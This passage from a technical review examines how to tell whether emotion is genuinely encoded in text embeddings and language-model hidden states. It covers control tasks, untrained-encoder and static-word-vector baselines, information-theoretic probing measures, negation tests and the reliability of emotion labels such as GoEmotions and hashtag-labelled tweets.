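A control task is useful only when items recur across the training and test sets. The highest possible accuracy on it is the share of test items that also occur in the training set, plus lucky guesses on the rest. This ceiling is high for words, because most words in a test corpus also occur in training, but near chance for sentences, because most occur only once.

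Suppose a linear probe is 60 percent accurate on six equally common emotions and an MLP is 62 percent accurate. If every sentence gets its own random label, both probes score about 17 percent on held-out sentences. Their selectivities are then 43 and 45 points, but the control has only subtracted the same constant from both accuracies, so it measures nothing about the probes. The word lexicons have the same problem, because each word occurs once and no test word appears in the training set.

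A sentence-level control must therefore attach the random labels to something that many sentences share, such as their forum, author, subject or most emotional word. Sentences from each group must appear in both the training and test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

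One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, so a probe can predict the label only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate per position but breaks any link between a label and its individual state. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they detect more than position.

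Both controls also apply to emotion. For example, a probe might predict the emotion of comments from 30 forums with 60 percent accuracy. The first control assigns each forum a random emotion, and a high score means that the embeddings reveal which forum a comment came from. The second shuffles the real labels within each forum, separately for the training and test data. If the probe then scores 35 percent, each forum's typical emotions account for about 35 of the original 60 points. The remaining 25 must come from differences between comments in the same forum.

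This would be worth trying on Zhang and Zhong's data, because most of their fear and surprise texts are rewritten or synthetic. A probe could learn that text in a language model's style is more likely to be fearful or surprised. Shuffling the labels separately within the real, rewritten and synthetic texts would show how much that raises the probe's score.

Ratings such as valence need a different formula. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values, trains the probe on them ten times, and reports 1 − (probe error / average control error). For emotion ratings this would add little to R², which already uses the average rating as its baseline, because a well-regularised probe trained on shuffled targets predicts roughly that average.

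### Untrained encoders

The other approach keeps the real labels but replaces the encoder's trained weights with random values. Everything else stays the same, including the tokens, the pooling and the probe.

A linear probe can score well even on an untrained encoder. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the output tagged 96.3 percent of words correctly, compared with 97.2 percent for ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6 percent for its second. Although accuracy was only 0.3 points higher for the second layer than for the untrained network, selectivity was 31.4 points compared with 20.6. This suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words when the layer was trained.

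Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran a similar comparison on several tasks. In one, the probe uses the vectors of two marked words to classify the relation between them, for example that one is an instrument used by the other. It was 55.8 percent accurate with ELMo's word vectors alone, 69.1 percent with one random layer on top and 75.2 percent with the trained layer. The random layer thus produced about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement over word vectors. A random layer mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe can learn to use it.

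The arithmetic is simplest for an encoder that gives every word a random vector r and averages the vectors. A linear probe's score for a text of m words is then

w·x + b = (1/m) Σ w·r + b

with the sum taken over the words. Each word adds its own fixed amount, w·r, whatever the rest of the text says. With 4,096 coordinates and linearly independent vectors, the probe can set these amounts freely for 4,096 different words. It can give "terrified" a high fear score and "soup" a low one, so a meaningless encoder is enough to build a decent detector of emotional vocabulary. An untrained transformer also mixes the words together, but much of this will still hold.

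That is why the baseline matters more for sentences than for single words. In the NRC-VAD test, Ciani and colleagues kept related words together, so the probe had to rate words that it had never seen and that had no close relatives in the training set. Random vectors would give it almost nothing to go on, apart from word pieces such as "-less". The best R² of 0.64 must therefore come mostly from what the encoder learned in training. The best linear score on GoEmotions, 0.59, does not allow the same inference, because comments in the training and test sets share most of their words. (Static word vectors are a harder baseline, since they already place "terrified" near "frightened".)

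### The data-processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the usual goal of probing. If a probe is supposed to find out how much information an embedding contains, the natural measure is mutual information. For an emotion label Y and a text X it is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the text and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty afterwards, both in bits. Six equally common emotions start at log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

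An encoder computes the embedding f(X) from the text and nothing else. A theorem called the data-processing inequality says that such a computation can't add information:

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

If no two texts have the same embedding, the text can in principle be recovered from its embedding, and the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild condition for contextual encoders such as BERT, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. The condition fails for averaged static vectors, which discard word order.

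An encoder trained on billions of words adds knowledge that isn't in the text, but that knowledge is the same for every text. It can make the emotion easier to work out from the words without changing the amount of information about the label.

So if the condition holds, a modern encoder's embedding contains exactly as much information about emotion as the text does. The same is true of an untrained encoder's embedding, and even of an encrypted copy of the text. Because the text contains information about fear, the embedding must too, and no experiment is needed to show this.

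Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe's results depend on more than the information in the vectors. They trained large neural probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT's vectors and from fastText, a set of static word vectors. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, but they gave better results in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

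### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed one a few months earlier. Their measure, V-information, depends on a set V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. It compares the best predictor in V that sees the input with the best one that doesn't:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

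H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the correct label y given x, "inf" is the lowest average that any predictor in V can reach or approach, and ∅ means no input. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

The fear probe from the first example gave the fearful sentence about the door a fear probability of 0.69 and the sentence about the soup a "not fear" probability of about 0.85. The log losses for those predictions are −log₂ 0.69 = 0.54 bits and −log₂ 0.85 = 0.23 bits, or about 0.39 on average. Without the embedding, the log loss would be 1 bit per label. If these two sentences were typical of a large dataset and no linear probe did better, the embeddings would have 0.61 bits of linearly usable information about fear.

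Suppose fear depends only on whether two coordinates of the embedding have the same sign, and all four sign combinations are equally common and arranged symmetrically. The mutual information between the embedding and the fear label is then 1 bit. A suitable MLP can use all of it, but the V-information for linear probes is zero.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through computation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its plain version contain the same information in the ordinary sense, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain one. An encoder could similarly turn a text in which fear is only implied into a vector from which fear can be read with a weighted sum.

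With linear predictors and a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, V-information equals R² times the variance of the ratings, apart from a choice of units. A linear R² on NRC-VAD therefore measures usable information, with V set to linear regression. *Data Checklist* (2024) also describes conditional V-information, which counts only what an input adds to a baseline the predictor already has.

### Description length

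V-information is defined using the best predictor in V, however many examples it takes to find. Voita and Titov's measure also counts the effort of finding it. They imagine that Alice has the embeddings and labels of a dataset, Bob has only the embeddings, and Alice has to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label that the probe predicts with probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total also includes the bits needed to communicate it.

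In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block has no probe to help it and costs log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | their embeddings)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. An embedding from which the probe learns quickly has a short description length.

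This invented example has two encoders, A and B, and 1,600 texts, half of them fearful. After training on 800 texts, the probe is 90 percent accurate with either encoder. The table shows the number of bits for each block.

| Texts in block | Probe trained on | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 100 texts | 60 | 95 |
| 201 to 400 | 200 texts | 100 | 160 |
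| 401 to 800 | 400 texts | 192 | 240 |
| 801 to 1,600 | 800 texts | 376 | 376 |
| Total | | 828 | 971 |

Although the accuracies are equal, the probe learned fear from A's embeddings almost immediately, while with B's it was barely better than guessing after 100 texts. The 143-bit difference comes entirely from the middle rows.

When Voita and Titov trained an MLP probe to predict part of speech from each of ELMo's two layers, accuracy was 97.5 percent for the first layer and 97.3 percent for the second, but the order reversed when they trained the probe from a different random start. The description lengths were 96 and 115 kilobits, and the difference between the layers was stable across random starts.

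Description length also separates real from random labels where accuracy fails. On ELMo's word vectors, the MLP was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags than on the real ones, 96.3 to 93.7 percent, but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly under eight of ten probe settings, while description length ranked them correctly under all ten. Description length still depends on the probe, because it measures how easily one kind of probe learns from the vectors. A downstream model with a different design may learn the same task more or less easily.

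### Simple or powerful probes?

Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe available, because a probe's performance gives a lower bound on mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. If a weak probe fails, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the information is missing. They also see no reason to penalise memorising, because knowing a language includes memorising what words mean. They doubt that the number of layers is a sensible measure of simplicity, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough.

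*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises another problem with selectivity. Its probe, which prompts a language model, scored 74.48 percent on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. To learn random tags, a probe must identify each word, and it gets the word's identity from the representation. A high control score may therefore partly reflect the encoder, even though the control is meant to measure only what the probe can learn.

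Hewitt and Liang argue for simpler probes because a powerful probe can itself construct the property from other clues. Their MLP often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspect that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and then combined them, which the linear probe was less able to do. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so a simpler probe would mislead more often.

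The two sides agree more than this suggests. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may be the better choice for grammatical relations between words, where its accuracy was 92.3 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for their simpler probe. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes can reveal how information is structured and whether later components could easily use it. A powerful probe is the right tool for estimating how much information can be recovered at all, but testing whether emotion can be read with a weighted sum requires a linear probe.

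There is still no agreed standard for which probe to use, and Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for reporting both linear and MLP probes in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*. For emotion, the choice of probe hardly affects the conclusion, because Ciani and colleagues found only a small gap between the two. The MLP's advantage on NRC-VAD can't come from memorising individual words, because it was tested on words it hadn't been trained on.

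### What a controlled linear score supports

Suppose a linear probe predicts fear in held-out texts, clearly beats the same probe on an untrained encoder, and keeps most of its lead when the labels are shuffled within forums or other groups. Fear is then linearly decodable from these embeddings, and the encoder's training has made it easier to extract. A short description length would also show that a few labelled texts are enough. This is most of what matters to someone building an emotion classifier, because a small linear layer on the frozen encoder should work on similar texts.

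A trained encoder may score higher than an untrained one simply because training gave words such as "afraid", "scared" and "panic" similar vectors, which requires no understanding of situations. The result therefore doesn't establish that the encoder represents fear as a concept. It also doesn't show that a downstream model uses the information.

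## Could vocabulary alone explain the score?

Vocabulary can explain a large part of the score. A linear probe given only the average of a story's static word vectors identifies the story's emotion far more often than chance, even if the story never names the emotion. Such a probe has to fail when the emotion depends on how words combine, as in "not terrible". There is some evidence that language models succeed on such texts, but few experiments have tested this for specific emotions.

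### Averaging static word vectors

Static vectors record which words often occur near each other. "Coffin" and "widow" have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts, even though they aren't synonyms. A probe can therefore detect grief from the words that usually surround it. *Disentangling Latent Emotions of Word Embeddings on Complex Emotional Narratives* (Wu and Jiang, 2019) used static GloVe vectors to predict how pleasant a speaker's emotion was from moment to moment in a recorded story. The model's agreement with the average rating was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.46 for human raters.

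In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how much of the published evidence for representations inside language models could come from such associations. For emotion, he followed the method of an Anthropic study, which computed emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories that were not supposed to name the emotion. Anthropic did not release its stories, so Barenholtz used a replication by Foluso Ogunlana, who gave the same prompt to a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompt bans the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the model has to convey the emotion through actions, sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the situation. Of 1,300 generated texts, 493 were discarded, almost all because they named an emotion anyway. That left 709 stories about 12 emotions and 98 neutral dialogues.

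Barenholtz first looked up the 300-number static vector of every word in a story and averaged them to get a single vector x. For each emotion e, he then computed a direction:

d_e = (mean of x over stories about e) − (mean of x over stories about the other emotions)

The next step removes variation that has nothing to do with emotion. Barenholtz found the directions u₁, …, u_k along which the neutral dialogues differ most from each other, taking enough of them to cover half of the variance, and subtracted them from the emotion direction:

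d_e − Σᵢ (d_e · uᵢ) uᵢ

This took 8 to 12 directions out of 300. A story's score for an emotion is its vector x multiplied by the cleaned-up direction. Barenholtz tested the scores on 188 stories from 25 topics held out for all twelve emotions, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a topic from training.

He built a second set of directions without stories. For each emotion, he took the static vector of the emotion's name, subtracted the average vector of the other eleven names, and cleaned up the result in the same way. The AUCs in the table are for one emotion against the other eleven, averaged over all twelve. For accuracy, the prediction is the emotion with the highest score.

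| Static vectors | AUC, directions from stories | AUC, directions from names | Accuracy, from stories | Accuracy, from names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.78 | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.80 | 51.1% | 31.4% |

Random guessing would give the correct emotion 8.3 percent of the time, and always choosing the most common emotion would be correct 11.2 percent of the time. The story directions give the correct emotion 41 to 51 percent of the time, even without word order or context.

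The names alone account for about three quarters of the AUC's margin over chance and a little more than half of the accuracy's. The words in a story are therefore generally closer to the name of its emotion than to the names of the others. Banning the name from a story doesn't change this, because related words are still there. Barenholtz points to Anthropic's example of a story about desperation, in which a man faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. The word "desperate" never appears, but many of the words that usually occur near it do.

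### Removing the emotion words

Stories written under a ban might be unusual, so Barenholtz also tested the Reddit comments in GoEmotions. He listed 244 words (the 27 emotion names, their synonyms and related forms) and removed every comment that contained one of them, which was about a quarter of both the training and the test data. The average AUC over the 27 emotions hardly changed, falling from 0.79 to 0.78 with GloVe, from 0.80 to 0.79 with Word2Vec and from 0.82 to 0.81 with fastText.

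Most of the signal in these comments therefore comes from words that don't name an emotion. Some of those words are still obvious cues. For example, the filter would presumably keep a comment containing "lol", which is a strong hint of amusement.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports a similar finding for a language model. Among the 20 documents containing the highest scores for each of 171 emotion directions, only 148 of 3,420 included the emotion's name, and the name was the highest-scoring token in only 9 of those 148. The directions therefore do more than detect a name, but, as with Barenholtz's result, they could still be responding to other words associated with the emotion.

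### How far contextual models exceed the baseline

Static vectors provide a baseline for probing accuracy. If a probe can decode an emotion from the static vectors for a set of texts, then decoding it from those texts doesn't require processing context. The result doesn't show that a language model or a modern encoder relies only on word associations, or how much better such a model would do.

The size of that advantage is unknown for the emotion stories, because Barenholtz did not run a language model on them. His results can't be compared with Anthropic's either, because the stories differ. His were written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that may write more formulaic stories than Claude, which would make the emotions easier to identify from vocabulary alone.

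The closest comparison on identical texts is about pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg computed a "pain direction" in 25 language models from short first-person sentences, such as one about a knife slicing into a finger. The control sentences described fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless sensations and neutral situations. Barenholtz then ran the same analysis on static vectors.

| Method | AUC, pain against controls |
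|---|---|
| Keyword counts | 0.73 |
| Averaged static vectors | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| 25 language models | 0.91 to 1.00 |

Static vectors close about half of the gap between keyword counts and the language models, whose figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the model's best layer. The difference was clearer on sentences about intense positive experiences. The directions from all 25 language models separated pain from these, but the static direction barely did, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71. Static vectors seem to capture that someone is having an intense experience, and the language models better distinguish whether it is painful.

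Barenholtz recommends reporting every decoding result next to a static baseline and describing the kind and size of the larger model's advantage. When he decoded the locations of places, a linear probe on Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.88, compared with roughly 0.5 for GloVe, but most of the improvement came from putting places in the right country. Even Llama-2-7B ordered places poorly within countries. The equivalent question for emotion is whether a contextual encoder is mainly better at separating pleasant from unpleasant texts, or also better at telling anger from disgust.

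Ciani and colleagues tested twelve encoders but no static word vectors, so it is unclear how much of their best linear R² of 0.64 on word ratings depends on newer methods. Adding GloVe would take little extra work, because the probes and data splits could stay the same.

### Related words in the training and test data

Word associations can also inflate a score through leakage, which happens when related words appear in both the training and test data. NRC-VAD contains "pleasure", "pleasures" and "pleasurable", as well as "calm", "chill" and "peaceful". An encoder gives the words in each group similar embeddings. If "calm" is in the training set, a probe can score "peaceful" correctly by giving it almost the same rating, which makes the probe look better at generalising than it is.

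Ciani and colleagues prevented leakage by keeping related words together. They used WordNet, a database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy of broader and narrower categories, and measured the similarity of two senses a and b with the Wu–Palmer formula:

similarity = 2 × depth(closest shared category) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

Depth is the distance from the top of the hierarchy. If two senses are at depth 8 and their closest shared category is at depth 7, their similarity is 14/16, or 0.875. If the closest shared category is at depth 2, their similarity is 0.25. Ciani and colleagues connected two words whenever their similarity was above a threshold. They applied the Leiden algorithm, which divides a network into clusters with many connections inside them and few between. They put each cluster entirely into one part of the data, and used a balancing procedure to keep the parts close to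 their intended sizes and give them similar average ratings.

For comparison, Ciani and colleagues made a second split based only on word forms. A program reduced each word to its stem, and words with the same stem stayed together. This morphological split keeps "pleasure" with "pleasures", but it can put "calm" in the training data and "peaceful" in the test data. If near-synonyms accounted for much of the score, the morphological split should give clearly higher scores than the semantic split. The table shows the cross-validated R² from the predictor-tuning stage, averaged over the twelve encoders.

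| Dataset and predictor | Semantic split | Morphological split |
|---|---|---|
| NRC-VAD, linear | 0.561 | 0.566 |
| NRC-VAD, k-nearest neighbours | 0.518 | 0.522 |
| NRC-EIL, linear | 0.456 | 0.463 |
| NRC-EIL, k-nearest neighbours | 0.442 | 0.455 |

Allowing near-synonyms on both sides of the train/test split changed the scores very little. For the linear probe, it added less than 0.01 on average. The largest difference was for k-nearest neighbours on NRC-EIL, which makes sense because that predictor depends directly on having similar words in the training data.

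Scores on the final test sets are harder to compare. The MLP on Linq Embed Mistral, for example, had an R² of 0.703 with the morphological split and 0.667 with the semantic one. That difference might suggest leakage, but the mean squared error was also higher with the morphological split, at 0.065 compared with 0.061. Both can be true only if the ratings in the morphological test set vary more. The semantic split also leaves out words missing from WordNet, so the two test sets come from different word lists.

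The small differences suggest that near-synonyms are not the main source of the scores. They could also mean that the semantic split misses many related words. WordNet has a deep hierarchy for nouns and verbs but not for adjectives, which make up much of the emotion vocabulary. Neither split is designed to account for words that are associated but different in kind. A coffin is a container and a widow is a person, so WordNet places them far apart, while static vectors place them much closer together. A probe trained on "coffin" could use this association to rate "widow".

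Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, shows that a probe can rely on vocabulary even when none of the test words appeared in training. He trained linear probes on the language model Gemma 3 1B to separate positive from negative adjectives in short template sentences, and tested them on adjectives left out of training. The probe was 100 percent accurate on the model's input vectors, before any layer had processed the sentence, because the vectors for words like "glorious" and "wonderful" are already close together. These input vectors are static, meaning they don't change with context, so anyone who probes a language model can get a static baseline by including layer 0.

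### Situations described without emotion words

Another approach is to write new texts in which the situation conveys the emotion. For *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 such vignettes covering eight emotions and paired each with a neutral scene. In one vignette, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photograph and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat. A reader recognises grief, although no word names it. Keeman then trained linear probes on the hidden states of six language models that had been prompted to classify the emotion.

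The probes separated emotional from neutral vignettes almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 1.00 for all six models. They gave 24 detailed but neutral descriptions an average emotion probability of only 0.04, so they were not simply detecting vivid writing. Telling the eight emotions apart was slightly harder, with an AUC between 0.93 and 0.99, compared with practically 1.00 for texts that contained emotion words.

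Keeman concludes from these results that the models do not merely spot keywords. The results show this for words that name emotions, but not for vocabulary in general. His baseline was a list of emotion and sentiment words, and such a list does not include "urn". Static vectors can connect "urn" to grief, and Barenholtz showed that they do well on stories of this kind. The way Keeman split the data may also have helped the probes. He wrote four vignettes for each combination of emotion and subject and divided them at random, so when a test vignette was about grief after a death, the training data usually included others on the same emotion and subject.

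His transfer test avoids that problem. Probes trained on crowdsourced texts with emotion words had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.85 on the vignettes for the two smallest models and 0.92 to 0.94 for the four larger ones. Probes trained on the vignettes had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words. Because different people wrote the two sets of texts in different styles, these results are better evidence of a general emotion concept than the scores within either set. The improvement with model size also suggests that the scores depend on more than fixed word associations. Running the same transfer test on static vectors would show how much more.

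*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) extended the collection to 192 matched pairs. In one pair, a father discovers that his daughter's college fund has been emptied by his brother. In the neutral version, he looks over a similar account statement and finds that the fund has grown. The characters, objects and length are nearly the same, but some words have to differ, such as "zero balance" and "withdrawal" in the first version and "grown" and "deposits" in the second.

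VADER, a program that adds up the sentiment of individual words, still distinguished emotional from neutral vignettes better than chance. Keeman traced this to words about the situations, such as "death" and "died", and found no emotion names among the strongly positive or negative words. The pairs therefore control for emotion names but not for words that describe bad events.

Keeman also tried a transformer that other researchers had fine-tuned to classify emotions in Reddit comments. It correctly classified 82.5 percent of texts with emotion words, but only 5.2 percent of the vignettes. The latter figure is below chance because the model assigned most of its probability to disgust regardless of the actual emotion.

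Barenholtz found that removing emotion words from GoEmotions lowers AUC by only about one point, which seems to conflict with Keeman's result. But Barenholtz computed new directions after removing the words and tested them on more Reddit comments, while Keeman applied an already trained classifier to a different kind of text. A general bias towards one label can also change accuracy without changing AUC. A classifier trained on ordinary comments may rely heavily on emotion words even if other words could replace them.

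### Negation and other combinations of words

A stricter test uses the same words for different emotions. Negation makes this easy. "The film was wonderful" and "the film was not terrible" are positive, while "the film was terrible" and "the film was not wonderful" are negative. Since a linear probe on static vectors gives each word a fixed score, let f be the total for "the film was", w the score for "wonderful", t for "terrible" and n for "not". To classify all four sentences correctly, the probe needs

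f + w > 0 and f + n + t > 0 for the positive sentences,

f + t < 0 and f + n + w < 0 for the negative ones.

Adding the first two conditions gives 2f + n + w + t > 0. Adding the last two gives 2f + n + w + t < 0. These can't both be true, so no set of word scores satisfies all the conditions. Averaging the vectors instead of adding them leads to the same contradiction. This is another form of the earlier "same sign" problem.

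Leung trained probes on sentences of this type, where sentiment depends on an adjective and whether it is negated. Accuracy was exactly 50 percent on Gemma's input vectors, then rose to 73 percent by layer 4, 88 percent by layer 5 and 100 percent at layer 8. The model's layers had combined the adjective with the negation in a form a linear probe could read, which static vectors cannot do. The test used only 64 held-out template sentences and covered only positive and negative sentiment. It shows that vocabulary can't explain every successful probe, but it doesn't show that probes for fear or disgust in natural text detect more than vocabulary.

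Dedicated text encoders may be worse at handling negation, since developers train them mainly to match texts on the same subject. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With the encoder BGE Large, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a similarity of 0.89 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation.

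Cao then compared many sentences with their negations and with other sentences that people had rated for similarity. When people judged the other sentence roughly equivalent to the original, the negation was still closer to the original in 52 percent of cases on average. The other sentence was usually closer only when it was a near-paraphrase (77 percent of cases).

These results suggest that a fear probe trained on ordinary texts could easily give "I was never afraid" a high score. They don't show that a probe would miss the negation, because a property can have little effect on overall similarity and still be easy to read with the right weights, as with the football and cooking texts above. Cao made the embeddings much more sensitive to negation by giving some coordinates more weight, without changing the encoder, so the embeddings must contain some information about negation. Testing a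 fear probe on pairs of plain and negated sentences would settle whether it misses negation for a given encoder.

Changing a text's tone while keeping the event the same is a weaker control. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had a language model describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. In one event, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation. The formal negative version says the change was "inadequately communicated", and the child-friendly one says the restaurant "didn't tell everyone well".

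For each event and style, Du and colleagues subtracted the hidden state of the negative text from that of the positive one. The average difference for new events pointed in almost the same direction as the average for the training events (cosine similarity 0.95 to 0.98). A sentiment direction that holds for both formal and child-friendly writing can't depend on a few particular words, but it could still depend on groups of related words, because the positive and negative texts use different vocabulary in every style.

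The shared direction also captured only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of the differences between individual pairs of texts. Part of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience. A single sentiment direction can therefore be reliable on average and still miss most of the difference between two particular texts.

Scenarios that differ only in a number come closer to holding vocabulary constant. Barenholtz notes that Anthropic's study includes such scenarios and that averaged word vectors can't be used to test them. But one scenario isn't enough to rule out vocabulary, because numbers have static vectors too, and a probe could learn that "90" is more frightening than "3". A better design uses two scenarios in which the same change has opposite effects. Changing 3 to 90 makes "The ambulance is 3 minutes away" more frightening and "The gunman is 3 minutes away" less frightening.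 With averaged static vectors, this change shifts the fear score by the same amount in both sentences, so a probe whose score rises for the ambulance and falls for the gunman must be using information about how the words combine.

Sarcasm is of limited use for testing whether vocabulary alone explains the score. Someone who says "Lovely, a parking ticket" is annoyed, but the words "parking ticket" are enough to suggest that. Detecting sarcasm requires recognizing a mismatch between the remark and the event, but detecting the speaker's emotion may not.

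Texts that mention an emotion without expressing it are more informative. "This leaflet explains how to treat a fear of flying" contains the word "fear", but its author isn't afraid. A probe that relies on vocabulary should label the sentence as fearful, and its false positive rate on similar sentences would show how often it mistakes a text's topic for the emotion it expresses. None of these studies scored a probe separately on such sentences or on sarcasm.

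## Are the emotion labels good enough to support the conclusion?

The labels are good enough to show that emotion can be decoded from embeddings, but not how accurately. Many record what a reader thought a writer felt, and readers often disagree. In a small test on MTEB's emotion tweets, two people chose the same emotion for only about half the tweets. Random errors in the labels lower a probe's score, while errors that follow a pattern can raise it, because a probe can learn the pattern.

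### Writer, text and reader

*Exploring Reliability of Gold Labels for Emotion Detection in Twitter* (Štajner, 2021) uses an example from earlier research, the headline "Italy defeats France in World Cup Final". The journalist who wrote it was probably neutral, but Italian and French readers would have had strong and opposite reactions. "Neutral", "joy" and "sadness" could all be correct labels, depending on whose emotion the label is meant to record. A label could also record the emotion the text itself expresses, whatever its writer felt.

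A probe can only detect a writer's feelings if the words reveal them. Someone who writes "Time for shopping" might be delighted or dreading it, and it's impossible to determine which from an embedding of those three words.

The GoEmotions labels are readers' guesses about what strangers felt, since raters judged the writer's emotion. According to Štajner, each comment's raters came from a pool of 82 people, and a label counted if more than one of them chose it. *Only ChatGPT gets me* (2025) reports that at least two raters agreed on at least one label for 94 percent of the comments. This is far better than chance, since if three raters each picked one of the 28 labels at random, at least two would match only about 10 percent of the time. It is still a weak test of agreement, because two raters out of five are enough.

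Surge AI, which sells data labelling, asked its own raters whether the original labels of 1,000 random GoEmotions comments were reasonably accurate, and they found strong errors in 308. Its examples of comments wrongly given a negative emotion include an expletive-filled version of "let's go". The company has an interest in finding fault with other people's labels. Its result is still compatible with the 94 percent, because two raters can misread the same slang in the same way. Merging the 27 emotions into Ekman's six, as Ciani and colleagues did before probing, removes disagreements between joy and excitement, but it doesn't correct errors such as a cheer labelled as anger.

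Crowd workers rated isolated words for the NRC lexicons, so the ratings describe what people associate with a word, not what a writer felt. A probe that predicts a low valence for "funeral" has learned such an association. Štajner cites a study by Mohammad and Turney in which people agreed more about the emotion a word is associated with than about the emotion it evokes in them. Associations are probably the easiest thing to label consistently, but they are also furthest from anyone's actual emotion.

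### Hashtags as labels

The people who wrote the MTEB Emotion tweets unknowingly labelled them with their own hashtags. Saravia, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *CARER*, collected tweets containing any of 339 hashtags and assigned each hashtag to one of eight emotions, so that #depressed and #grief meant sadness, #mad meant anger, and #strange meant surprise. They used the last hashtag in each tweet as its label and replaced hashtags with a placeholder so that a classifier couldn't simply read the answer. This gave them more than 660,000 labelled tweets without anyone having to read them, though they call the labels "noisy".

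The released dataset doesn't quite match this description. It has a "love" category, which the paper never mentions, and lacks the disgust category, which the paper includes in both its eight-emotion and six-emotion versions. The section on how the labels were made is blank on the dataset's Hugging Face page, so it is unclear which tweets were labeled "love" or whether the other labels follow the paper's procedure exactly.

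Štajner tested hashtag labels on a similar dataset. She took 210 tweets, 35 for each of Ekman's six emotions, and had six trained annotators choose the emotion that best matched the writer's, or "neutral". No annotator chose the hashtag's emotion for 42 percent of the tweets, and all six chose it for only 8 percent. Fear was the worst case. No annotator chose it for 71 percent of the tweets with a fear hashtag.

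Her examples show why. One tweet labelled fear reads "Courage is the path that leads from to action". The missing word is evidently the hashtag, which the writer used as part of the sentence, so fear was the tweet's topic, not the writer's emotion. Another tweet labelled fear reports dirty underwear on the floor of a men's room, but all six annotators chose disgust. In other cases, the hashtag seemed to name the emotion the tweet was meant to provoke in certain readers.

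The annotators also disagreed. The tweet "At the dentist bright and early" got three votes for joy, two for neutral and one for sadness. Štajner checked every annotation by hand and judged at most 1 percent of each annotator's labels to be mistakes, so most of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the tweets.

The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

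κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often the annotators use each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For Štajner's annotators, the average κ was 0.41 between two people and 0.17 between a person and the hashtag.

That second figure probably understates the accuracy of the hashtags somewhat. Annotators could answer "neutral", but there was no neutral hashtag label, so every neutral answer counted as a disagreement. A writer who adds #fear may also really be afraid for reasons the tweet doesn't mention. The cause of the disagreement makes little difference to a probing experiment, though, because the probe can't recover an emotion that the text doesn't reveal without the hashtag.

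### How well people do on the MTEB tweets

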